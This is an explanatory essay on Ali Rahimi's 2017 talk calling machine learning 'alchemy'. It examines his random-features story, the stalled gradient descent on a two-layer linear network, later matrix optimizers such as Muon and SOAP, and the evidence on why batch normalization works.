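# Ali Rahimi's 2017 talk "machine learning has become alchemy": its arguments and how they have held up

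## What did Rahimi mean by calling machine learning alchemy?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a machine learning researcher at Google, told a conference in Long Beach, California, that "machine learning has become alchemy". He meant that researchers in his field had many methods that worked but knew too little about why. Rahimi wrote the speech with Benjamin Recht, his longtime co-author. They published a text of it, "Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks", on 5 December and clarifications six days later. The comparison was still in use seven years later, when the computer scientist Zico Kolter (2024) offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*, a workshop keynote at the same conference.

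Rahimi spoke at the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), which drew 8,000 people, according to the trade publication Synced (2017). CodyWild, a user of a paper-summary website, put the audience for the speech at several thousand researchers. The conference's Test of Time award honours a paper that has kept its influence for about a decade, and NeurIPS records that the 2017 award went to Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, from the 2007 meeting. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the talk was entertaining but the comparison to alchemy was insulting and wrong.

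These researchers build deep networks, which are functions made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list on. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) invent a bank's credit-scoring network as an example. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections. It takes in a long list of facts about a loan applicant and outputs a score between 1 and 1,000.

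At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. But the programmers have millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and from these they compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. They then change all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeat this many times, a method called gradient descent. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the direction at each step from a small batch of examples. The procedure works without anyone knowing what a given weight does or why such a simple method finds good weights. Practitioners have added many refinements, such as batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, and have tended to keep whatever improved the results.

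### The story of the random features

Rahimi spent the first half of the speech on how the winning paper came about. The story is his example of a field where people had to explain their work, so his argument depends on it, even though it sounds like nostalgia.

In 2007 the method to beat was the kernel machine, of which the support vector machine (SVM) is the best-known kind. A kernel k(x, y) measures how alike two data points are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. To make a prediction at a new point x, the machine compares x with the N training points and adds up the results, giving each comparison its own weight:

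f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + c₂k(x₂, x) + … + c_N k(x_N, x)

Training is slow on large datasets because it compares pairs of data points, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, N. Rahimi and Recht estimated that training on half a million examples might take days on the most powerful workstation.

Their way out rests on Bochner's theorem, a classical result of harmonic analysis. Take a kernel that depends only on the difference between two points. Under mild conditions it is an average of cosine waves: draw a random frequency ω from the right probability distribution, compute cos(ω·(x − y)), and the average over many draws comes to k(x, y). So one can draw D frequencies once, without looking at the data, and replace every point x by a list z(x) of D cosines and D sines, scaled by 1/√D. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up gives roughly the kernel:

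k(x, y) ≈ z(x)·z(y)

When this is substituted into the long sum, all N terms contain the same factor z(x), so f(x) ≈ w·z(x), where w is one list of 2D weights. One can fit w directly by a form of least squares, without first finding the N old weights, so the size of the problem depends on D rather than N. Carnegie Mellon University's course demonstration *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random Kitchen Sinks* (2021) illustrates how few random functions can be enough. With 30 random cosines, an ordinary regression sorted 200 points into their two classes without a mistake, though these were the same points the lecturer had used to fit it.

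The "≈" has a price. An average of D random values between −1 and 1 typically misses its target by up to 1/√D, so reproducing the kernel to within 1% takes about 10,000 random frequencies. (To be 95% sure of that accuracy for even one pair of points, by the inequality in the paper, one would need about 74,000.) Rahimi and Recht had used far fewer, with these test errors:

| Dataset | Training examples | Random frequencies (D) | Error with random features | Error of exact SVM |
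|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6% | 11% |
| Census | 18,000 | 500 | 5% | 9% |
| Adult | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Forest Cover | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6% | 2.2% |

With 300 frequencies, the approximation of the kernel can easily be off by 6%, yet it did better than the original kernel on three of the four datasets. An approximation should not outperform what it approximates, and Rahimi presented this result to the audience as a puzzle that the prize-winning paper had left open.

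The puzzle is somewhat smaller than Rahimi made it sound. His and Recht's method beat SVMs by wide margins on CPU and Census, but they took the SVM error rates for those datasets from other people's publications. On Adult, where they reproduced the SVM result themselves, the gain was 0.2 points. On Forest Cover, the method did five times worse than the exact SVM. They explained that sums of smooth waves suit interpolation, while Forest Cover calls for something closer to memorizing the examples. A second kind of random feature in the same paper, which divides the space with randomly placed grids, matched the SVM's 2.2% error on Forest Cover and took 25 minutes, compared with the SVM's 44 hours. Still, by the kernel arithmetic, a few hundred frequencies should not have come anywhere near the SVM on the other three datasets.

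Rahimi said that he and Recht went back to work out of fear. At a poster session, authors stand next to a summary of their paper and answer questions from whoever stops by, and at NIPS in those years that included some formidable theorists. Rahimi called them the "rigor police" and named Nati Srebro, Shai Ben-David, Ofer Dekel and Manfred Warmuth, among others. Two more papers followed in 2008. In the first, "Uniform Approximation of Functions with Random Bases", Rahimi and Recht stopped trying to approximate a kernel and showed that weighted sums of randomly drawn functions can themselves approximate a broad class of functions. *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), an annotated reading list, recommends this paper together with its two companions.

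In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* they then bounded the error on new data. Suppose there are m training points and K random functions. With high probability the expected loss of the fitted predictor exceeds that of the best function in a certain class by no more than a constant times

1/√m + 1/√K

The class contains the functions that can be built without putting a large weight on any random function that is unlikely to be drawn. The bound doesn't involve a kernel, so it had been a mistake to worry about how closely the random functions approximated one, and there was no reason for the SVM's accuracy to be an upper limit. The new bound is numerically no tighter than the old one. With K at 500, the second term is already 0.045 before the constants multiply it. The bound would not have predicted the figures in the table, but it showed the authors what their method was doing.

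They also checked their proof's assumption that the size of the weights is capped, which they had ignored when running the method. After fitting the Adult data 500 times with different values of K, they found that the largest weight shrinks as K grows, fast enough for the cap to make no difference. They could not settle by proof whether the class of functions was rich enough to be useful, and wrote that experiments on real data were the most reliable way to find out. On three datasets, they compared random functions with AdaBoost, which picks its functions carefully one at a time. The random version needed more functions but was almost as accurate and ran between ten and a thousand times faster.

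The trick itself was not new. Random layers go back to the earliest neural networks, as the authors acknowledged, and the reading list cites 1994 work by Yoh-Han Pao and colleagues on an idea that is at least very similar. Much of the trilogy's contribution was its explanation of the trick, which is why the trilogy served Rahimi so well as a model.

Rahimi then said that he missed the rigor police and wished they would come back. Many listeners took this as a call for gatekeepers. In the follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht conceded that the term had backfired and said it stood for "an inner voice that holds our arguments to a higher standard". They had named particular people because they often ask themselves whether they would dare to present an argument to one of them. This is a real retreat, because in Rahimi's story their own standards had evidently not stopped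 them from submitting the first paper with the puzzle still in it. They solved it only when they faced the prospect of other people's questions.

### From good glass to bad theory

Rahimi acknowledged the field's progress before he criticized it. By 2017 researchers shared their code, measured their work on common benchmarks and could reproduce one another's results. Their programs beat human champions at Go and recognized speech and the objects in photographs. But he said that things had got worse in some respects, and he disliked the self-congratulation. In response to the popular slogan that machine learning was the new electricity, he proposed calling it alchemy.

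Rahimi argued that alchemy worked, crediting alchemists with metallurgy, textile dyes, modern glass-making and medicines. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cure diseases, and most of their theories had to be abandoned before the chemistry and physics of the 1700s could arrive. A field can therefore produce useful things for a long time while being wrong about why they work. That is tolerable for someone building a photo-sharing service but not, he thought, in systems that govern health care and public debate. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes him as also including elections, while Cappelen and Dever, who cite the video, quote a shorter version.

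In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht wrote that they had meant the word "not as a pejorative" and had in mind a way of working that yields practical results. Mentioning leeches in front of several thousand colleagues may still have given offence, but the structure of the argument supports their explanation. In Rahimi's account, people abandoned the theory behind alchemy but went on making glass. By analogy, machine learning would keep its networks and discard the accepted explanations of them.

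Matthew Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a news story for the journal *Science*, distinguished this complaint from two others that people easily confuse with it. One is reproducibility, the difficulty researchers have in replicating each other's results. The other is the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a particular system reached a particular conclusion. Rahimi's subject was why one training method or network design succeeds and another fails, although Synced's reporter took it to be the black box problem. François Chollet, also at Google, spoke to Hutson of "cargo-cult practices" and of "folklore and magic spells" when describing how people choose among these methods and designs.

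Rahimi made a factual claim, that researchers understand little of why their methods work, and a value claim, that high-stakes systems should rest on understanding. His evidence for the first was a small problem on which gradient descent gets stuck and the standard explanation of batch normalization. He supported the second mainly with his own wish to live in a society built on knowledge. A sceptic can accept the factual claim and still reject the value claim. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years, on evidence that it helped, before anyone worked out its mechanism, and a sceptic might argue that a network that has passed thorough tests can be used on the same basis.

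Rahimi's best answer is probably that a test shows only how a method performs under similar conditions, and that we need to know why a method works to tell when it will stop working. Cappelen and Dever give further reasons for wanting to understand high-stakes systems. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know what to change before she applies again, and wants some assurance that the refusal wasn't arbitrary. The bank wants to find its errors. These are good reasons, but they concern individual decisions, so they belong to the black-box problem. Even a complete theory of gradient descent might not help the applicant.

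### How well the comparison fits

Rahimi's account of alchemy is loose as history. People smelted copper, made glass and dyed cloth thousands of years before the first alchemical writings, so alchemists can at most have improved these crafts. Leeches are the wrong example, because doctors let blood to correct an imbalance of four bodily humours. Paracelsus, who did more than anyone to bring alchemy into medicine, attacked the doctrine that such imbalances cause illness. Alchemists also did more than mix things and hope. Isaac Newton, whom Synced's reporter names among the pioneers who displaced alchemy, spent decades on alchemical experiments and kept careful notes of them. The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, reports that alchemy is now seen as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry, "more proto-science than hocus-pocus".

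The errors about leeches and metals do not undermine Rahimi's argument, which needs only one case of long practical success under a false theory. He could have used medicine instead. The reappraisal of alchemy is more awkward for him. If alchemy was a stage that chemistry had to pass through, the comparison is a reason for patience at least as much as for alarm. Dijkgraaf draws that conclusion. He points out that engineers improved steam engines for decades before anybody derived the laws of thermodynamics from them, and that shipwrights shaped good hulls for millennia before the equations of fluid flow appeared in the 19th century. He hopes for a golden age of modern alchemy in nanophysics, gene editing and AI, but warns that the old alchemy "overpromised and underdelivered" and that people today put too much trust in algorithms. He and Rahimi both want a period of consolidation to follow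 the tinkering. Dijkgraaf treats this alternation as the natural rhythm of science, whereas in Rahimi's experience researchers did the consolidating work when somebody at a poster might ask for it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak found a closer parallel in cryptography. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he mentions that when he teaches the subject, he often compares its state before Claude Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy. For centuries people designed ciphers by ingenuity and trusted them until somebody broke them. In the 1940s Shannon defined perfect secrecy mathematically, and in 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a public line. Cryptography made the change Rahimi wanted for machine learning, and theory gave it tools that centuries of tinkering had not. But cryptographers had a stronger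 motive to develop theory, because failed attempts to break a cipher are weak evidence that it is secure. Anyone can measure a network's error rate on fresh data, which makes it much easier to work without a theory.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) had compared AI to alchemy long before Rahimi, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. His charge was nearly the opposite of Rahimi's, because he argued that AI did not work. He described dramatic early successes followed by unexpected difficulty. A chess program that its makers had announced with great confidence lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice, and US agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation with little result. Dreyfus thought the difficulty arose because the tasks required forms of thought that no digital computer could carry out, such as a person's sense, at the edge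 of awareness, of which part of a chessboard deserves attention. Later successes, such as a computer's win over the world chess champion in 1997, are a fair reply to Dreyfus but not to Rahimi, who had already accepted that machine learning worked.

Cappelen and Dever think Rahimi was right but did not go far enough. They imagine an applicant who receives a credit score of 550, and ask what makes that number a statement about her creditworthiness rather than just the result of a long calculation. They argue that AI companies present their products as telling us things, but have no theory that would justify this. Alfred, an engineer they invent to argue the opposing case, regards all this as loose talk. He says that when a program prints that a mole has a 73% chance of being malignant, the programmer is the one speaking. His opponent answers that a perverse programmer could then attach the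 words "guilty of second degree murder" to the same output and turn a medical program into a legal one. Alfred finds that absurd, because training on moles made the network a detector of malignancy. He has thereby conceded that the meaning depends on something besides the programmer's words. Cappelen and Dever want a theory of what that something is, which an explanation of why training works would not by itself supply.

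## Does gradient descent fail on a simple problem, as he said?

Rahimi's evidence against gradient descent was an experiment that could run on a laptop. He trained a two-layer linear network, which maps an input x to W1·W2·x, to reproduce A·x for a fixed matrix A. A perfect solution exists, because W1 and W2 can be chosen so that their product is A. Gradient descent reduced the loss quickly at first, then slowed almost to a stop while the loss was still above zero.

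The difficulty was supposed to come from the matrix A. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is its condition number. A problem with a very large condition number is called ill-conditioned. Rahimi said A's condition number was 10²⁰.

Rahimi and Recht released the code with their addendum, in a notebook titled *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*. In it, A is a 10-by-6 matrix, and the network learns from 1,000 random inputs. They ran both plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, for 3,000 steps at each of four step sizes. The loss fell by a few orders of magnitude but did not reach zero. Levenberg-Marquardt, a method from the mid-20th century, started from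 the same weights and got much further within the roughly 190 steps shown in the final plot.

Rahimi ruled out two explanations for the slow progress. The first was a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had proved in 1989 that two-layer linear networks have no such points. The second was noise in the data, but the targets here are exact, and the notebook reports similar curves when the expected loss is minimized directly, as if there were unlimited data.

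### Why the small components come last

The mathematics is short. Take the loss as ½‖W1W2 − A‖², half the sum of the squared errors in the entries of the product. Consider one direction, in which A stretches by s, and suppose the layers are balanced, so that each supplies an equal factor. If the first supplies a and the second b, the network stretches by p = ab, and this direction adds ½(ab − s)² to the loss. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b(s − p) and b in proportion to a(s − p). The product therefore moves towards s at the rate

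(a² + b²)(s − p) = 2p(s − p)

Once p is close to s, the remaining error shrinks at a rate of about 2s, so gradient descent learns large singular values faster than small ones.

*The Optimization Trajectory of Two-Layer Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a blog post that derives the full curves, compares the two-layer network with a one-layer network. If a single matrix W replaces the product W1W2, the error shrinks at the same rate in every direction, whatever the singular values of A. So A's condition number only matters because of the second layer, which adds nothing to what the network can compute. This result is for squared error and doesn't generalize to every loss. In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) found that an extra linear layer can speed up gradient descent when the loss is based on fourth or higher powers.

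Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, which limits how much a bigger step can speed up the slow ones. A step of size η multiplies the error in a direction by roughly 1 − 2ηs, where s is the singular value for that direction. If η is larger than 1/s_max, where s_max is the largest singular value, the factor for that direction drops below −1 and the error grows with each step. (Later experiments found that real networks trained with full-batch gradient descent tend to approach this kind of limit.) With η capped at 1/s_max, the slowest direction, which has the smallest singular value s_min, keeps at least a fraction 1 − 2s_min/s_max of its error at every step, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to the condition number, s_max/s_min.

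Suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.001, and the step size is 0.5. Near the solution, each step multiplies the error in the large component by 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0, so gradient descent fits that component almost at once. The factor for the small component is 0.999, so its error halves only about every 693 steps. With a condition number of 10²⁰ and the same step size, halving the smallest component's error would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ steps, or about two million years at a million steps a second.

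Levenberg-Marquardt avoids this by treating the network's output as linear in the weights and using least squares to find the weight change that would then remove the whole error. The notebook applies 5% or 20% of that change and repeats. It leaves out the damping term used in the textbook method. In effect, the method divides the movement in each direction by the curvature there, so a small component gets a proportionally bigger push. At 20%, the error in every direction halves about every three steps, whether s is 1 or 0.001.

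The network in the notebook has only 96 weights, so the least-squares problem is easy to solve. In general the method needs a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a language model with 150 million weights, which is small by current standards, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries, or 90 petabytes at four bytes each. The work of solving the equations directly also grows with the cube of the number of weights. People who train large networks have known about such methods for decades, but they use gradient descent because it needs far less memory and computation.

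### How ill-conditioned was the example?

The derivation is sound, but Rahimi's experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looked on stage. A colleague told him and Recht that the matrix's condition number, 10²⁰, seemed high. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so if a matrix's largest singular value is 1, rounding its entries typically changes all its singular values by about 10⁻¹⁶. That is much larger than a singular value of 10⁻²⁰, so a computer can store such a matrix only in special cases, such as when the tiny numbers are in a separate row.

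*An Addendum to Alchemy* replied that the behavior was similar with the condition number reduced to 10⁵. The notebook suggests that this similarity is an artifact of its code, which fills a 10×6 matrix A with random numbers and multiplies the rows by evenly spaced factors running from 1 to the chosen "condition number". The nine largest factors are within a factor of nine of each other. Since A has only six columns, the nine rows they multiply almost completely determine its singular values, and the true condition number is in the tens whatever number the user chooses. If Rahimi's slide came from the same code, it didn't show what gradient descent does at a condition number of 10²⁰ or 10⁵.

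Why then was it slow? The likeliest culprit is the starting point. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, give a formula for the curvature of a two-layer linear network, and it contains the current weights and the inputs but not A. The notebook draws its starting weights at random with a typical size of 1, without balancing the layers. By a rough calculation from the formula, the steepest direction at the start is then about a thousand times as curved as the flattest. That is plenty to make gradient descent crawl, and it supports Rahimi's general point about curvature, but it has little to do with the awkward matrix he blamed. (There is a smaller slip too. For Levenberg-Marquardt the notebook squares the sum of the errors, whereas for the other methods it sums the squares. This shifts the curve up or down without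 changing how fast it falls.)

Gradient descent's slow progress may not matter, however. In the worked case, leaving out the small component adds ½ × 0.001² to the loss, a millionth of what leaving out the large component would add. The loss on new data would rise by the same amount. The notebook plots its losses on a logarithmic scale, where the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² looks as large as the difference between 1 and 10⁻⁶. On a linear scale, gradient descent would appear to have solved the problem. When real data are noisy, the noise often corrupts the smallest components most, so learning them last or not at all can be an advantage.

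Still, a component that contributes little to average loss can be important. Its contribution may be small because it concerns a rare kind of case, and for someone with that kind of case it may be the only component that matters. We can't tell from the example how often that happens. The example does show that gradient descent can stop far short of the best possible fit for reasons unrelated to the data, which practitioners should know when they see a flat loss curve, but it gives no reason to expect bad predictions.

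### Models that suit the optimizer

Rahimi and Recht themselves conceded a more damaging point, that an optimizer that reaches a lower training error sooner can give a worse test error. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so the designs that survive suit those methods. "Our models are simply selected to work well with backprop", they wrote, referring to the procedure that computes the gradients. They called this dependence a leaky abstraction, an engineer's term for a component that can't be replaced without knowing how the others work inside.

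The concession weakens the case for replacing gradient descent, but it helps explain why the method has worked so well in practice. If people discard the networks that gradient descent cannot train, ill-conditioning will rarely be a problem in the ones they keep. Zhao and colleagues show how skip connections, a popular design choice, reduce ill-conditioning. A skip connection adds a layer's input, multiplied by some number β, to its output. In the simplest case, where the layer only stretches along fixed axes, this adds β to every singular value. With singular values of 1 and 0.001 and β = 1, the condition number drops from 1,000 to about 2. They also found that in linear networks of fixed width the condition number grows with the square of the depth, and that widening the layers in proportion to the depth can offset this growth. Engineers had adopted skip connections and wide layers years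 earlier because they worked. These results provide part of the explanation Rahimi wanted, although most of the proofs cover only linear networks.

### The email from Boris

Rahimi also showed cases in which training had gone wrong for reasons that seemed absurdly small. One came from an email by a colleague he called Boris. Another team had changed how TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, rounds numbers internally. It now rounded to the nearest value instead of cutting off the extra digits, and Boris's error rate rose from under 25% to about 99.97%.

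Within days, another colleague traced this to the rounding of a setting in Adam, though the audience could have taken it as proof that gradient descent is fragile. Adam keeps a running average of each squared gradient, in which the old average has a weight of 0.999 and the newest value a weight of 0.001. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so new values had no weight and the algorithm ended up dividing by zero. Low-precision arithmetic would explain this. In a format with eight significant binary digits, the values nearest to 0.999 are 0.996 and 1, so truncation gives 0.996, which is usable, while rounding gives 1. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was "a software bug, not an algorithmic bug".

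They stood by the other two examples, which came from TensorFlow's public list of reported problems. In both, adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. This can happen because computer addition rounds after every operation, so the order affects the last digit, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference. This makes it hard to reproduce a result exactly, but two runs from different random starting weights also end in different places, often with much the same accuracy. They did not say in the addendum that either of these solutions was worse, and accuracy collapsed only in the Boris case, which they had to withdraw.

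### Linear algebra as an everyday tool

Rahimi asked for large-scale linear solvers and matrix factorization to become everyday tools, as easy to use as gradient descent. This request has held up better than his example, since there is now a family of optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix.

Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it can't correct for a slow direction that runs across many weights. Shampoo, from 2018, does this with two matrices of running totals for each weight matrix. It builds them from the gradient G, one for the rows (GGᵀ) and one for the columns (GᵀG), and multiplies the gradient on each side by an inverse root of the corresponding matrix. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the two matrices contain 34 million numbers, while the full curvature matrix would contain 280 trillion. SOAP factorizes Shampoo's two matrices to find their main directions,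 rotates the gradient to match, runs Adam there and rotates the result back.

Muon, from 2024, stores less. It averages recent gradients into one matrix, then replaces that matrix with the nearest one whose singular values all equal 1. It approximates this replacement by repeated matrix multiplication. If the average has components of size 1 and 0.001, Muon moves equally far along both, as Rahimi's example requires. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proposes that such a step beats a plain gradient step roughly when a layer's gradient is spread over more directions than the layer's inputs.

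Developers now train large commercial models this way. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mentions that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon for its Kimi K2 models, and sums up the evidence as showing that Muon is roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW (the standard version of Adam) on models with billions of weights. Other estimates are lower. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon on models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Muon's advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1 times with a less suitable rule for adjusting its settings to model size. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites earlier work in which the saving in data shrank as models grew.

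The largest of these comparisons comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models of up to 72 billion weights on one to three trillion tokens (fragments of words), and both SOAP and Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. Scores on tests of ability changed less consistently. For a model with 30 billion weights, switching to Muon at the same batch size raised the average mathematics score from 79.7% to 82.5% and left coding at 62.2%. For the largest model, Muon with a doubled batch raised coding from 59.0% to 63.5% but lowered mathematics from 84.0% to 80.8%. The clearest benefit was that SOAP and Muon still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW got worse. Large batches let developers spread the work over more chips and finish sooner.

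SOAP and Muon were not easy to set up. SOAP's standard code updates its directions only every ten steps or so, from slightly old gradients, and this made training diverge on a model of eight billion weights until Khona and colleagues recomputed the directions at every step. AdamW's calculations can be split among processors in any way, since each weight needs only its own history, but SOAP and Muon need whole matrices in one place. NVIDIA wrote new software to arrange that and released it publicly. AdamW is also still used alongside the newer methods. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) notes that Muon's published recipe leaves a model's first and last layers to AdamW.

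All three optimizers reshape the gradient, but none solves the full least-squares problem that Levenberg-Marquardt solves. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much this limits them. They applied Gauss-Newton, which is Levenberg-Marquardt without the damping, to language models of up to 150 million weights. To avoid storing the enormous matrix, they used Muon to solve each step's problem approximately. With extremely large batches, Gauss-Newton reached the target loss in 54 steps, against 292 for SOAP, and a version that treated each layer separately took 78. With batches of up to four million tokens, though, Gauss-Newton did no better than SOAP, and their implementation ran about 1.5 times slower than ordinary training.

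## Was he right that nobody knew why batch normalization works?

Rahimi's other technical example was batch normalization, which most of his audience used. It speeds up the training of deep networks, and in 2017 the accepted reason was that it reduces internal covariate shift. Rahimi doubted that anyone had shown this. Later experiments supported his doubt, but he went too far when he said that researchers knew "almost nothing" about the method.

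Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method at Google. Each unit of a layer produces one number per example, its activation. For each unit, the method computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of these numbers over the current training batch, and replaces each number x by

y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β along with its weights. Suppose a unit's activations for a batch of four images are 3, 5, 5 and 11. Their mean is 6 and their variance is 9, so subtracting 6 and dividing by 3 gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If the network learns γ = 3 and β = 6, it gets the original numbers back, so normalizing does not limit what it can compute.

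During training, then, a unit's output for one image depends on which other images are in the batch. After training, engineers replace the batch's mean and variance with fixed averages. A mismatch between the batch values and the fixed averages is a frequent cause of unnoticed losses of accuracy, according to *Batch normalization*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE.

Ioffe and Szegedy found that they had to build the normalization into the network. In early experiments they computed the mean and variance outside the gradient calculation, and the model blew up. Suppose a unit adds a learned constant to its output. Gradient descent raises the constant to lower the loss, but subtracting the mean cancels the increase. The loss doesn't change, so the next step raises the constant again, and it keeps growing. When the gradient calculation includes the subtraction, the gradient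 for that constant is zero, so the constant doesn't grow.

With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in one-fourteenth as many training steps. A group of normalized networks then had the right label among its top five guesses for all but 4.8% of the test images, which beat the best published result and human raters. According to *BatchNorm ten years on*, a viewer's notes on a talk Ioffe gave in 2025, training took a month on ordinary processors, 15 days with normalization, and three days once the team also used the larger step sizes that normalization allowed.

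### The accepted explanation

Covariate shift is the statistical term for a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, as when someone trains a classifier on daytime photographs and uses it on nighttime ones. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea to the layers inside a network. The upper layers take the lower layers' outputs as input, and every training step changes the lower layers' weights, which changes the distribution of those outputs. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in the distribution of activations during training internal covariate shift.

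They expected this to slow training because the upper layers must keep readjusting. They also worried about the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks apply to their activations. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but less than 0.007 at 5. If the sigmoid's inputs move far from 0, the gradient nearly vanishes and the layers below barely learn. Engineers mostly avoided this by using other activation functions and small learning rates, but keeping the distribution of inputs stable seemed like a more general solution. Researchers had also known since the 1990s that a network trains faster when its inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, so it seemed natural to normalize the inputs to every layer in the same way.

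Rahimi asked his listeners whether they wanted to understand why reducing this shift speeds up gradient descent, to see evidence that batch normalization reduces it, and to know what the shift is. He did not object to using the method, and said he had flown to the conference on an airplane he only vaguely understood. The published text also says that batch normalization "works amazingly well", but Rahimi left that sentence out on stage. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, he and Recht blamed the omission on "stage panic" and conceded that it might have made the whole passage sound dismissive.

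It was reasonable to ask what the shift is, even though Ioffe and Szegedy had defined it, because their definition doesn't settle which changes in a distribution count or how to measure them. The method also doesn't keep the distribution fixed. It sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, then scales by γ and adds β, so the next stage receives inputs with mean β and standard deviation γ, both of which change as the network learns. A plot in the 2015 paper gives a little evidence that the method reduces the shift, since the inputs to one typical unit of a small digit-recognition network drift less with normalization. But the field lacked a test of whether the drift was what slowed training.

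### Putting the shift back in

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran such a test in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They cite the talk and thank Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. They trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Normalization made training much faster, and test accuracy was 83% with it and 80% without. But plots of how the distributions of activations moved during training looked nearly alike for the two networks.

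They then deliberately shifted the distributions by adding random noise to every activation after each normalization layer and changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. By the 2015 account, this should have destroyed the benefit of normalization. But the noisy network trained almost as fast as the normalized one and much faster than the ordinary one, although its distributions were less stable than the ordinary network's. The same noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

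But the next normalization layer can cancel a shift that is common to the whole batch, as the computer scientist Roger Grosse explains in a University of Toronto lecture, *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay* (2022). Adding 10 to each of the numbers 3, 5, 5 and 11 raises their mean from 6 to 16 but leaves the normalized values unchanged. So later layers may have removed much of the disturbance in the noisy network. They can't have removed all of it, because part of the noise differed from image to image, and because Santurkar and colleagues added the noise before the layer's nonlinear function, which distorts a shift.

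Grosse therefore separates two claims. The first is that normalization helps by keeping the previous layer's activations centred, and the noise experiment counts against it. The second is that off-centre activations make the optimization problem ill-conditioned, and that normalization prevents this by whatever means. Take a linear unit with 100 independent inputs, each with variance 1. If every input has mean 0, the squared-error loss is equally curved in all directions. If every input has mean 1, the loss is 101 times as curved in one direction as in the others, which slows gradient descent in the way Rahimi complained about in his two-layer example. LeCun pointed out this problem in 1991. A later normalization layer removes it even if the activations stay off-centre, so the experiment doesn't rule out the second claim. If that claim is right, Ioffe and Szegedy identified a real problem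 but gave it a misleading name. Grosse suggested testing the claim as a class project.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of internal covariate shift closer to what matters for training. A layer's gradient is correct only while the other layers stay fixed, but training updates all the layers at once. They therefore defined the shift as ‖G − G′‖, where G is the gradient a layer uses and G′ is the gradient it would have had if the earlier layers had already been updated, with the same batch and the layer's own weights unchanged.

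Normalization often increased the shift. The clearest case was a network of 25 linear layers, a much deeper relative of Rahimi's example, trained to reproduce a random 10-by-10 matrix. The layers were linear and every training step used all 1,000 inputs, so neither nonlinear functions nor random batch selection could affect the result. In the ordinary network, the shift was almost zero throughout. In the normalized network, a layer's gradients before and after the earlier layers were updated were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

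That answers Rahimi's question of whether batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift. It does not do so reliably, at least in the networks on which Santurkar and colleagues measured it. His question of what the shift is remains unsettled, because one must choose between a definition in words and a measurement that often rises when batch normalization is added. And if networks train faster without any reduction in the shift, it makes little sense to ask why reducing it speeds up training.

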